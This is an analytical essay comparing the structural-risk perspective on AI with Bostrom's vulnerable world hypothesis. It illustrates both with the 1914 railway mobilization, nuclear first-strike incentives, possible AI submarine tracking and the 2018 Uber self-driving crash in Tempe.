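# Structural risk and the vulnerable world hypothesis as accounts of danger from AI

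## The two accounts and what separates them

The structural perspective and the vulnerable world hypothesis are two accounts of how technology can endanger a society, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) governance draw on both. According to the structural perspective, a technology can do great harm even when it works as intended and nobody misuses it, because it changes the incentives of people, firms and states. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that some level of technology will devastate civilization by default, unless the world first becomes much better at policing individuals and at getting states to cooperate. Both accounts were published in 2019, nine months apart.

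Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe wrote *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a February 2019 essay on the American law and security website Lawfare, for the people drawing up AI policy. Zwetsloot was a doctoral student in political science at Yale, and Dafoe directed the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In about a year, governments had announced billions of dollars in funding and adopted nearly 20 national plans. Zwetsloot and Dafoe feared that these initiatives would address too few problems and consider too few remedies, because most analysts sorted the dangers of AI into only two categories.

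In November the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who worked at the same Oxford institute, published *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* in the journal Global Policy. The paper has a wider subject, invention in general, and discusses AI mainly as one example among several and as a tool of surveillance. Bostrom wanted to develop concepts for thinking about inventions that could wreck the civilization that makes them, and to work out what the possibility of such inventions implies for mass surveillance and world government.

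The authors knew one another's work. Bostrom thanks Dafoe for comments, and the reading list in 80,000 Hours' *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* includes a paper on machine superintelligence that the two men wrote with Carrick Flynn. The hypothesis was also in circulation before the Lawfare essay came out. LessWrong's bibliography *Vulnerable world hypothesis* lists a November 2018 blog post about it by the economist Robin Hanson. Some overlap might be expected between two accounts from one small circle, and these overlap more than their reputations suggest.

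### Accidents, misuse and structure

By 2019 analysts commonly divided the risks of AI into accidents and misuse. In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's summary, an accident is harm from a system that behaves in a way nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road and hits something. Misuse is harm from a person who uses a system unethically, most plainly with malice, as when someone fakes a video to disrupt politics or uses a small drone that finds its own target and bombs it. People who worried about accidents asked engineers for algorithms that humans can inspect and that work reliably in unfamiliar conditions. People who worried about misuse looked to fields such as biotechnology, where the same research can heal or kill, and discussed reviewing papers before publication.

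Zwetsloot and Dafoe kept both categories but objected that each directs attention to the last step in a causal chain, the person who abused the technology or the system that failed. Policy then concentrates on the same step, through ethics guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous products and punishment for culprits. The chain is often much longer and offers more places to intervene. They open with the example of the European railways of 1914. On a prominent reading of the First World War's origins, the railways put pressure on governments to mobilize hastily, even though the trains ran as planned.

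They borrow the social science distinction between agency and structure to explain what the categories of misuse and accident leave out. Agency is what a particular person or organization chooses to do, and structure is the set of incentives and circumstances in which everyone chooses. Someone who sees a harm as misuse would prevent it by changing the motives, incentives or access of a malicious individual, while someone who sees it as an accident would want a more patient, competent or cautious engineer. Both expect the danger to shrink if one agent behaves differently. An analyst who takes the structural perspective starts by assuming that in many situations it would shrink little or not at all. With an avalanche, they suggest, it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

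*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an essay that draws on their work, explains the reasoning behind the comparison. Many people could set off the avalanche, so anyone trying to prevent it by changing people's behaviour has to stop all of them. Suppose, for illustration, that a hundred skiers cross a slope and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of starting a slide. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4 per cent. If one skier stays at home, the figure is still about 99.4 per cent. If the slope is made gentler, so that each skier's chance falls to 0.1 per cent, the total falls to about 10 per cent. Bostrom writes in a note that when several actors can each take a step independently, the probability that at least one does approaches one as the number of actors grows.

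The skier example gives less support to the structural assumption when there are only two skiers on the slope, because persuading one to stay at home cuts the danger roughly in half. For a rivalry between two states or two firms, the assumption needs a different defence. One party's restraint may simply let the other take its place, so that the danger continues, though whether this happens depends on the case.

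Zwetsloot and Dafoe turn the perspective into two questions. One is whether AI could change incentives in ways that push even well-meaning and competent decision-makers towards harmful or risky choices. None of their examples requires anything to malfunction. The main one is nuclear deterrence. If AI helped a state to find and destroy an opponent's hidden missiles, both sides would have reason to escalate early in a crisis, and war could follow without any AI system taking part in the fighting. If AI helps hackers more than it helps defenders, states will feel more pressure to break into one another's networks in advance. In the economic examples, AI may give large firms a growing cost advantage and so produce monopolies, make it attractive to replace workers with machines, or make personal data so easy to collect and sell that privacy erodes.

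They also give a checklist that applies to other technologies. Does the technology make defensive preparations look like offensive ones? Does it spread easily? Does it add to uncertainty and misunderstanding? Does it create trade-offs between private gain and public harm, or between safety and performance? Does it make a competition look winner-take-all?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe also ask the reverse question, how existing incentives affect what people do with AI. They ask why those involved in the fatal crash of an Uber test car in 2018 took the risk, a question that can reveal the incentives behind what looks like a plain accident. Their military example is Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence. Work knew that autonomous weapons carry a serious risk of accidents, but he expected the United States to adopt them if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from operating at machine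 speed. More caution on Work's part would not change that pressure.

Later writers have often treated structural risk as a third category beside accidents and misuse. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) quotes Zwetsloot and Dafoe but uses the term for AI's broader effects on society, such as joblessness and military conflict. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reserves it for unintended harms whose causes build up slowly, and excludes those harms from its scope. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) still objects that the usual division into accidents and misuse neglects structural risks. Zwetsloot and Dafoe, however, proposed a perspective that an analyst can take on any risk, including accidents and misuse. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* points out that, on that reading, it makes no sense to ask what proportion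 of AI risk is structural, although *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* describes the large majority of it as structural.

### A world that is vulnerable by default

Bostrom compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been various shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not yet drawn one, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it cannot put a ball back.

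Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point attain a set of capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

Bostrom's "semi-anarchic default condition" describes the present world order and has three features. First, states have a limited capacity for preventive policing, so they cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make a forbidden act virtually impossible, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly oppose. Second, the world has a limited capacity for global governance, with no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake. Third, motives vary widely. Many actors pursue money, power, status or comfort, while a few,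 the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" for the absence of a government above states, but Bostrom's term also covers disorder within them. Even well-run states fail to prevent some murders, and these failures would do far more harm if murderers had much better weapons.

Bostrom also defines how severe the harm must be. Civilizational devastation means that at least 15 per cent of humanity dies, that world GDP drops by more than half and stays down for over a decade, or that something equally bad happens. Today 15 per cent of humanity would be about 1.2 billion people. Bostrom notes that this share is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu, and that world GDP fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a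 few years. He deliberately sets the threshold below human extinction because he is asking when the present world order becomes dangerous enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic change. People who distrust surveillance or world government might accept a good deal of either to avert a catastrophe well short of extinction.

Bostrom sorts the possible vulnerabilities into four types:

- A Type-1 vulnerability is a technology so destructive and easy to use that a few ill-intentioned people make devastation extremely likely. His example is "easy nukes", a world in which anybody can make an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery.
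- In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors can each cause devastation and have incentives to do so, or to take actions that risk it. His example is a nuclear rivalry in which the side that strikes first escapes retaliation.
- In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many actors each have an incentive to do slight damage that adds up to devastation. His example is a climate so sensitive to greenhouse gases that it warms by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius.
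- A Type-0 vulnerability is a technology with a hidden risk that even well-coordinated actors would wrongly accept. His example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the planet into "strange matter".

Type-1 differs from both Type-2 classes in motive. Only a person with very unusual values would blow up a city when doing so would badly harm him, so the Type-1 danger arises when so many people have the means that some of them will use it. How many people it takes depends on how much damage each can do. Bostrom compares a small nuclear device with a pathogen, each of which would take five semi-skilled people a year to make. Most cities would plausibly survive the bombs, so the bomb may not meet the definition. The pathogen would meet it if a single release could kill billions, because one success anywhere would be enough. The Type-2 classes require only people acting out of ordinary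 fear or for profit or convenience.

Type-0 is harder to distinguish from Type-2a, and Bostrom explains the difference with an example from the Manhattan Project. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations indicated that it would not. Bostrom imagines that the calculations had instead left a 1 per cent chance of ignition, and that settling the question would have taken ten more years of study. The project's leaders would presumably have wished that humanity could wait, but they might have tested the bomb anyway for fear that Hitler would get one first. If the atmosphere had then ignited, it would have been an accident in the everyday sense, since nobody wanted it. Bostrom counts it as Type-2a because rivalry drove the decision. It would be Type-0 only if the leaders would have gone ahead even with adequate coordination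 and had merely been wrong about the odds. Zwetsloot and Dafoe likewise look beyond the immediate cause of an accident to the pressures behind it.

Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, but adds that it would be unreasonable, on the available evidence, to be at all confident that it is false. Even if it is true, civilization is not necessarily doomed, because the hypothesis predicts devastation only if the world order does not change enough. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) names a rough converse, the Friendly World Hypothesis, according to which it is extremely unlikely that any set of capabilities will make ruin nearly inevitable, even if the world order stays as it is. He says he implicitly believed this for most of his life, but he is unsettled by how well a danger can be hidden. He imagines a planet with a carbon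 dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sands under a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants have never seen a fire and would find the idea absurd. Once they understand the chemistry, any of them can start a fire that would burn through everything in its path.

### Externalities and collective action problems

Both accounts rely heavily on two ideas from economics. A risk externality is a risk that an actor imposes on others without compensating them. A collective action problem is a situation in which each actor does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had coordinated.

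Bostrom has an example that contains both accounts. In it, almost anyone can perform an act that saves them a fraction X of their yearly income, but civilization collapses if half the world does it. Half the world is about four billion people, so each of them contributes roughly a four-billionth of the damage and keeps all of the saving. Bostrom suspects that an X of less than 1 per cent might tempt enough people. Making humanity twice as altruistic, so that it took 2 per cent to tempt them, would prevent the collapse only if X was between 1 and 2 per cent.

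An externality can exist without a collective action problem. A single factory may poison a river for the people downstream, and a court can make the owner pay. In a collective action problem, the actors are among the victims. They would all gain from a limit that applied to all of them, but none gains from limiting only itself.

Nielsen describes safety as roughly a public good, because its benefits reach people who have not paid for it and the market therefore supplies too little. One classic remedy is a Pigouvian tax, which charges a producer for the harm its product does to others, and Nielsen wonders about an "AI danger tax" modeled on a carbon tax. He concedes that such a tax is harder to design when the harms are still in the future. It would also need an authority to collect it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe observe that within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can change every firm's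 incentives at once, and that the biggest obstacle tends to be regulators' lack of resources and competence. Between countries, there is no overarching authority that can do this, a gap Bostrom describes as limited global governance.

### Structure against technology

People often distinguish the accounts by saying that structural risk locates danger in society and the vulnerable world hypothesis locates it in technology. Nielsen (2025) reads the hypothesis this way in *ASI existential risk*. He argues that the danger of artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) lies primarily in the technological power it confers. Faster discovery may lower the barriers to "recipes for ruin" such as engineered pathogens, even if no AI system ever goes rogue.

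Type-1 fits this reading well, but much of the rest of Bostrom's paper does not. He defines both Type-2 classes by incentives, and says outright that the vulnerability in these classes comes from stronger incentives for destructive actions, not from destruction getting easier. He also uses "technology" in its broadest sense, counting institutional designs, organizational techniques and ideologies as possible black balls, so the word cannot mark the border between technology and society. In his conclusions, he traces civilization's exposure to "two structural properties of the contemporary world order", the lack of capacity for preventive policing and for global governance. The same invention could therefore be a black ball under one world order and survivable under another. Nielsen's earlier notes contain a similar thought about biology. Whether a molecule can start a pandemic depends partly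 on which antibodies existing immune systems can make, so physics and the current state of technology do not by themselves determine what is ruinous.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe also give technology a large role, and one of their two questions is entirely about it. Dafoe had written his doctoral thesis on technological determinism, the family of views that stress how far technology shapes society and follows its own course. In a 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, when he was director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, he responded to an old saying that technology merely opens a door by arguing that military and economic competition forces people through it.

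Dafoe's historical case is Japan. As he tells it, the Tokugawa rulers gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, and Japan did largely without firearms for about 200 years. In 1853 Commodore Perry arrived with American steamships and cannon, and Japan went through fifteen years of upheaval and then industrialized as fast as it could. The decision to give up guns lasted only until a better-armed power chose to overturn it. Both the steamships and the rivalry are needed to explain what happened, so the case is hard to classify under "structure" or "technology" alone.

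Both accounts also give reasons to doubt remedies that work on one agent at a time. Bostrom writes that one actor's decision to be more cautious may not help much against a Type-2a vulnerability and would do basically nothing against Type-1 or Type-2b. He doubts that even halving the number of people in the apocalyptic residual would help much, and estimates that it would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. The estimate rests on our not knowing whether a future black ball would require one such person, or hundreds, or many thousands. Halving the residual shrinks it by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3 of an order of magnitude. If the number required is equally likely to fall in any of four orders of magnitude, that lowers the chance of devastation by 0.3 ÷ 4, or about 8 percentage points.

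Bostrom makes an exception for Type-2a vulnerabilities, where the actors may be only two superpowers or a handful of states, and a change in attitude among a few of them could help a lot. He remarks that a first-strike advantage would be much less alarming between countries that regard each other as Finland and Sweden do.

### The differences that remain

| | Structural perspective | Vulnerable world hypothesis |
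|---|---|---|
| Kind of account | A way of examining any risk | A claim about the future, true or false |
| Holds fixed | Actors, often competent and well-meaning | The semi-anarchic default condition |
| Varies | Incentives and environment, technology included | The technology that people attain |
| Harm that counts | Any size | 15 per cent of the world population dead, or world GDP down by more than half for over a decade |
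| Remedy | A change to one situation | A general capacity to prevent devastation |

Zwetsloot and Dafoe consider how the same people would act in different circumstances, whereas Bostrom holds the world order fixed and varies the inventions to find those that would be fatal. His remedies do the reverse, changing the world order while invention continues. One consequence is that his definitions cover incentives to use a technology but not incentives to invent it. He does discuss incentives to invent elsewhere. He describes prospectors reaching into the urn of inventions for gold, glory and citations, recommends slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, and in a footnote classes a race to build superintelligent machines as Type-2a. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe make the pressures on developers one of their two main questions, so they have more to say about harms that arise while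 a technology is still being built.

A structural analyst has least to say about Type-0, which is by definition bad luck that coordination would not have prevented. Clear-cut examples are scarce, though. Bostrom admits that even the runaway physics experiment may partly result from incentives, since the people who fund accelerators may value curiosity more, and safety less, than the public that pays, and nations compete for scientific prestige.

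The accounts differ just as much over what counts as a danger. Zwetsloot and Dafoe set no minimum level of harm, and their examples range from one road death to nuclear war and include monopolies and lost privacy. Bostrom describes the attacks of 11 September 2001 as insignificantly small by the standards of his paper. He also requires devastation to be nearly certain, a condition that attracts less notice than the death toll. A technology that doubled the yearly chance of nuclear war from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent would raise the chance of at least one such war over a century from about 10 to about 18 per cent. That would be a grave structural risk, but it would fall far short of making devastation extremely likely. Showing that AI raises the odds of a catastrophe is therefore not enough to show that the world is vulnerable in Bostrom's sense.

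Bostrom wants protection against any dangerous technology that might be invented. A measure aimed at one technology, such as closer vetting of staff in some biological laboratories, covers only some cases and may work only for a time. General protection would require both extremely effective preventive policing and global governance strong enough to bind states. He counts this as one reason to build those capacities, but does not judge whether the reasons for building them outweigh the reasons against. He grants that they could help despots suppress rebellion, or leave the world with a single government that a pernicious ideology might permanently capture. He thinks it might be prudent to begin with the partial measures.

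Zwetsloot and Dafoe look for ways to change the situation at hand, such as a regulation, a liability rule or a treaty. They write that a collective norm needs a sufficiently common definition of the problem, consensus on where to draw the lines, the technical means to monitor them and the political means to punish violators, and that it may still fail with all of these in place. They cite two encouraging examples: the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences during the Cold War, and the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Bostrom also cites the Montreal Protocol as a success, but contrasts it with decades of limited nuclear disarmament and weak action on climate change.

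Much of the disagreement over remedies is about how much warning there will be. Bostrom argues that international agreements can take decades, while the last chance to act may come soon after a vulnerability becomes obvious to everyone, or even before. If he is right, a remedy designed for a specific situation will sometimes come after the damage, and only a capacity that already exists will work. Someone who expects smaller harms to provide early warning has good reason to prefer specific rules and avoid the risks of a standing system of control. Neither text establishes which expectation is sounder for AI, and the answer may differ between uses of AI.

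The two accounts can be applied to a particular danger by asking what change would remove it and which intervention would bring that change about. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which the Montreal Protocol phased out, are also potent greenhouse gases. Bostrom imagines a history in which industry needed far more of them and their effect on the climate was delayed and dramatic. One manufacturer that stopped making them would not have removed that danger, because competitors would have supplied its customers. A cheap and harmless substitute would have removed it, which points to research. So would a charge on every producer, which points to a tax, or a common limit with inspections, which points to a treaty. If some governments had refused to sign and carried on producing, removing the danger would have required creating a power able to bind them, which is the intervention Bostrom describes.

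## Railways in 1914 and the nuclear first strike

The two accounts nearly agree on the railways of 1914 and the nuclear first strike. In both cases, equipment that works as intended may give even a government that wants only to be safe a reason to act before its rivals. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use both cases as examples, and Bostrom draws on nuclear strategy for his Type-2a vulnerability, in which powerful actors have incentives to cause devastation.

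### War by timetable

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb nationalist shot dead the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. With Germany's support, Austria-Hungary prepared to punish Serbia. Russia backed Serbia, France backed Russia, and within six weeks the great powers were at war. The British historian A. J. P. Taylor described the war as "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables".

*Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*, Derrick's talk for Britain's National Archives, describes the railway system Taylor had in mind. The continental powers relied on vast conscript armies, including reservists whom the government had to call up, and only trains could carry them to the frontier in time. Prussia had shown the value of moving troops by rail in 1870, when it gathered 462,000 soldiers on the French border against 270,000 Frenchmen. By 1914 Europe's track had tripled to 180,000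 miles, and the number of trains that a double line could carry in a day had risen from 12 to 60. The Germans built very long platforms in quiet villages near the French and Belgian borders so that troop trains could unload there.

Planners had to work out the schedules in advance, because each train needed a free line, a locomotive and a place to unload. The schedules interlocked, so a government that stopped halfway, or called up only part of its army, risked leaving men and wagons in the wrong places for the later stages. Mobilization was therefore close to all-or-nothing. Speed mattered as much as completeness, because Germany expected to fight France and Russia together, and its Schlieffen Plan was to beat France before Russia was ready. Each day that Russia prepared and Germany did not made the plan less workable, even if the Russians meant their preparations as a precaution.

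*New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017) recounts how the last week of July followed this pattern. On 24 and 25 July the Russian government decided on secret measures that would let it mobilize faster. On 28 July Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, warned that Germany's military position was worsening daily. The next day the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, learned that Russia had ordered a partial mobilization against Austria-Hungary. He changed course, and at 3 a.m. on 30 July he demanded that Vienna accept a negotiated settlement. Later that day Russia ordered general mobilization. On 31 July the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, offered by telegram to press France and Russia to accept any reasonable German proposal, but Berlin had probably heard about the Russian order before he drafted the telegram.

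### What historians dispute

The historian Marc Trachtenberg largely accepts that Russia's general mobilization cut short a negotiation that would normally have ended in agreement. But he points out that the governments were negotiating only because military preparations had convinced them that war was near. Bethmann had thought the Russians were bluffing until they began to mobilize. Their preparations persuaded him to negotiate, but also made it dangerous for him to wait for the result.

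Two scholars who reply to Trachtenberg in the same forum attribute the war to German decisions. Dale Copeland argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia, because this might be its last chance to fight before Russia grew too strong. He considers the order in which the armies mobilized a distraction. Stephen Schuker argues that only Germany's leaders looked for an excuse to strike first, and that they had no intelligence showing that a rearmed Russia would turn hostile. Robert Jervis, who introduces the exchange, thinks German fears were not unreasonable and doubts that historians will ever agree for long.

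Other writers also give the timetables a smaller role. The National Interest's *The Great War* says the version of the argument in Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August* is mistaken, and reports that historians now give more weight to German responsibility. The historian Holger Herwig describes a collection in which eleven scholars traced the war to decisions made by perhaps five to ten people in each country. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list six views of who caused the war, including one between accident and design, in which Germany knowingly risked a continental war for gains and the gamble failed.

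Zwetsloot and Dafoe claim only that the railways may have contributed to the war's outbreak and scope, and they acknowledge the debate. Most of these findings are compatible with that claim. The case gives less support to their starting assumption that, in many situations, changing one agent's behaviour would leave the danger much the same. If Copeland is right, a different government in Berlin might have prevented the war, while slower trains might only have delayed it. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that in crises a great deal depends on the ideas and character of key individuals.

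The leaders of 1914 may also have misunderstood their own technology. Van Evera (1984), in *Cult of the Offensive*, argues that railways favoured the defender, while Europeans believed that the attacker had the advantage. They had largely overlooked the lessons of several recent wars, including the American Civil War and the Russo-Japanese War. Derrick mentions that Belgian railway workers sabotaged their own network to slow the German advance, which is one way an invader can lose the use of the trains. If Van Evera is right, the pressure to move first rested partly on a false belief. The pressure was still real, but better military analysis could have relieved it without any change to the railways.

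### Why a secure second strike matters

According to The National Interest, Tuchman's interpretation had considerable value during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, whether or not it was mistaken. By then, the question was whether a state would gain an advantage by using nuclear weapons first. A state has a second-strike capability if enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack for it to retaliate with devastating force.

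Bostrom describes how difficult it was to build a nuclear force that could survive a first strike and retaliate. Before the mid-1960s, American war plans leaned much more towards a pre-emptive strike on the Soviet nuclear arsenal in a crisis. The United States briefly kept some of its bombers in the air at all times, which was very costly and made accidental or unauthorized attacks more likely. Hardened silos could protect missiles on land, but a state with enough missiles in silos to be sure of retaliating might also have enough to disarm its rival. Submarines were particularly helpful because strategists thought an attacker had practically no chance of destroying the whole fleet at once. In 1985, the Soviet Union added road-mobile missile launchers.

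In Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario, these protections fail. He imagines that submarines had been easy to track, and that one nuclear explosion could destroy other nuclear weapons over a much wider radius. He also imagines that missile launches had been so hard to detect that a state could not fire its own missiles before the enemy's arrived. The side that struck first would then have survived relatively unscathed, or might at least have believed it would. This belief was easier to hold at the time because war planners largely ignored nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause.

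This scenario differs from the real Cold War in the incentive to use nuclear weapons first. It involves no more weapons than the real Cold War, when the superpowers' arsenals peaked at 70,000 warheads. Even a government with no wish to conquer anyone has this incentive, because restraint no longer protects it. Its rival could disarm it in one blow, and might do so for fear of being disarmed first.

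A simple calculation shows how such a government might choose. Let peace be worth 0, being struck −100 and striking first −20, since even a successful attacker would suffer some retaliation and fallout. Let *p* be the chance the government assigns to its rival attacking if it waits. Waiting is then worth −100*p* on average, so striking first is better than waiting once *p* exceeds 20 per cent. If a new way of finding submarines raises the value of striking first to −5, the threshold falls to 5 per cent. If second strikes are secure, striking first is also worth −100 and is never better than waiting, however likely the government thinks an attack is.

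Suppose that each of two governments puts the chance that the other will attack at 10 per cent. If the threshold for striking first is 20 per cent, both wait, and each can see that the other has reason to wait. If the threshold is 5 per cent, both have reason to strike, and each can work out that the other does. Each then raises its estimate from 10 per cent towards certainty, although neither has become more hostile. Bostrom cites the strategist Thomas Schelling on how mutual fear could set off a dash to all-out war.

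Peace is still the best outcome for both governments in this example, so they can gain from reassuring each other. Jervis teaches his students a harsher case, the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which refusing to cooperate is the only rational choice for each side even though both would do better if they both cooperated. He recalls that a student occasionally asks who put the people in that situation, and a structural analyst would ask the same question.

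Reassurance would fail in the first-strike example if a government valued striking above peace. Bostrom imagines technology that makes land or raw materials so valuable that a government would prefer conquest to peace. Copeland's account of Germany also fits this case. Suppose a government expects peace to leave it at the mercy of a growing rival and so values peace at −30. Striking, valued at −20, is then the better choice even if the government sees no chance of being attacked. A promise not to attack would not change its mind, because it fears long-term decline more than a surprise attack.

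The First World War killed far less than 15 per cent of humanity, so it falls below Bostrom's threshold. Whether a nuclear rivalry meets his definition depends on how often crises occur and how dangerous each one is. Suppose a serious crisis occurs every five years, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of a first strike. Over a century, the chance of at least one strike is about 18 per cent. If the loss of secure forces raises the chance in each crisis to 10 per cent, the chance over the century rises to about 88 per cent.

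### Whether AI could expose the missiles

In 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe reported the worry that AI might let some states closely track submarines and command systems, as well as missiles on land, by collecting and processing more data. In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe argued that such extreme risks could emerge even if AI stopped advancing and people only added more data, sensors and computing power.

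Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered the scenario as an illustration and left open how plausible it was. The attacker would have to find the submarines, track them until its weapons arrived and destroy nearly all of them. It would also have to disable silos, mobile launchers and command posts before anyone could order a reply. Suppose ten submarines are at sea and the attacker has an independent 90 per cent chance of sinking each. The chance of sinking all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, and a single survivor could destroy many cities. If the chance of sinking each submarine is 99 per cent, the chance of sinking all ten is about 90 per cent.

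Tracking could therefore improve a great deal before a disarming strike became likely to succeed, and the last few improvements would matter most. However, the chances of finding each submarine may not be independent, because a sensor that can find one may find every other submarine of the same design, and a single countermeasure may hide the whole fleet. AI could also help submarines hide, for example by planning patrol routes around the enemy's sensors.

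The capability described in the 2019 argument would be dangerous, but the argument does not establish that any state has acquired it. To judge that, an analyst would need to know how often a navy can locate its rival's submarines, how long it can follow them and how many at once. Navies guard this information closely, and general progress in AI is a poor guide to it. The secrecy creates its own danger, similar to the one Van Evera describes for 1914. A government that cannot measure its rival's abilities may assume the worst and put its missiles on higher alert, which makes an accidental launch more likely even if its submarines are still safe.

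### How competition spreads a dangerous technology

A state has an obvious reason to develop submarine tracking, even if the world would be safer without it. Dafoe had worked out a general version of this point in his doctoral research, which led to a paper on who, if anyone, controls technological change. He explained the paper's argument in the 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. People can choose which technologies to use, but every way of life needs resources, and groups compete for them. If one group adopts a technology that gives it an economic or military advantage, the others must eventually adopt it too or lose resources to that group.

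Dafoe describes this as selection at several levels. Psychology and culture shape local choices. Economic and military competition limits which of those choices can last. Above that, a society must be able to survive in its natural environment. Because military defeats are rare, much of the pressure comes from anticipating them. Dafoe calls this "vicarious selection", a term from a historian of aviation. Just as engineers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of crashing aeroplanes, a government can imagine losing a war and change course to avoid it.

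The spread of military railways fits this pattern. Derrick recounts that after its defeat in 1870, France had a railway regiment like Germany's, and its army pressed for lines to the German frontier. Each line made sense as a response to a rival. Together the lines created a system of rapid mobilization, which could arise without anyone wanting it.

Bostrom defines vulnerabilities by what happens once people attain a dangerous capability, and Dafoe's mechanism explains why some will attain it even if most would prefer that nobody did. Because there is no authority above states, nobody can reliably stop a state from developing the weapon or using it.

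Many historians and sociologists of technology reject this sort of explanation. When they study how people developed a particular machine, they find rival visions, dead ends and deliberate choices. Dafoe replies that the two kinds of explanation suit different scales. Someone who studied only wind and thrown stones could explain ripples but would miss the Moon's effect on the tides. He concedes that competition is hard to separate from ideology, since a government may want a weapon out of fear or a desire for military greatness.

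A more serious difficulty is that the mechanism can seem to explain any outcome. One can say that competition forced a society to adopt a weapon or, if the society has not adopted it, that competition eventually will force it to. Testing the idea would require predicting how long a refusal can last. Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that Japan could do without guns for so long because it was an island and hard to invade.

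Wiblin also doubted that Britain, which has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, chooses its technologies out of fear of invasion. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, though he thought appeals to national security still influence domestic politics. A secure nuclear deterrent may give a modern state some of the freedom that the sea gave Japan. The state would be freer to forgo other weapons, but it could not safely ignore a technology that threatened the deterrent.

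### Three ways to remove the incentive

One remedy is to make retaliation secure, which discourages a first strike. A state can do this without an agreement. If it hides its missiles well, its rival has no reason to attack, and the state has less to fear even if the rival's missiles remain exposed. One actor's choice can therefore change the whole situation in this case, contrary to the usual assumption in structural accounts that it cannot. The choice of weapon matters, however, because a large force of missiles in silos may threaten the rival's forces as well as protect the state's own. In 1914 the equivalent would have been a German war plan that did not need a head start, and if railways favoured the defender, a defensive plan might have been enough. Even with secure forces, both sides can still destroy each other, and a new sensor may later expose those forces.

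Arms control can help keep retaliation secure, as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did. A defence too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles that survived a first strike, so the treaty's limits on missile defences helped ensure that a country striking first would still face retaliation. A comparable agreement might keep submarine-tracking sensors and vessels out of certain waters. Inspectors could look for ships and seabed equipment, but checking what software a navy runs on the data it already collects would be much harder.

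The most ambitious remedy is an authority able to forbid the weapon. Bostrom points out that better policing within states cannot solve a Type-2a problem, because the states themselves have the incentive to cause destruction. The authority would have to bind even states with strong reasons to break an agreement or refuse to sign it. After the Second World War, many of the scientists who had built the atomic bomb favoured international control of atomic energy, but they had little influence.

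Dafoe's mechanism suggests that disarmament could last under a world authority because it would have no outside rival. Japan's renunciation of guns lasted until such a rival arrived. The transition could still be dangerous, because a state that expected to lose its weapons might see a last chance to use them, much as Germany, in Copeland's account, saw a last chance to fight Russia.

Secure forces and a narrow treaty are more practical remedies for submarine tracking than the stronger authority Bostrom argues for, because a state that loses one hiding place may find another. His argument is more persuasive for a weapon against which no protection is possible. He recommends using times of relative peace to build stronger mechanisms for resolving international disputes.

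## The Uber self-driving car crash of 2018

An Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. Unlike the railways of 1914, which may have helped to bring on a war while working as planned, the car had a technical failure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the crash to argue that commercial and career pressures can lie behind such failures. They wrote nine months before the end of the federal investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States. The NTSB's final report is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

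### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own automated driving system. A 44-year-old operator sat at the wheel and was supposed to be ready to take over. Just before 10 p.m., the car was driving itself at about 45 mph on a road with street lights. A 49-year-old woman, whom the public broadcaster KPBS (2019) named as Elaine Herzberg, was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk.

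The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. A car at that speed can stop in little more than two seconds, but the software kept changing how it classified her. It switched several times between vehicle and unknown object, starting with vehicle, then classified her as a bicycle with 2.6 seconds left and changed the classification twice more. Each change made the software discard its record of her movements, so it kept treating her as a new object that was standing still or travelling along the next lane. Uber had also not programmed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although the fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times and Uber trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers.

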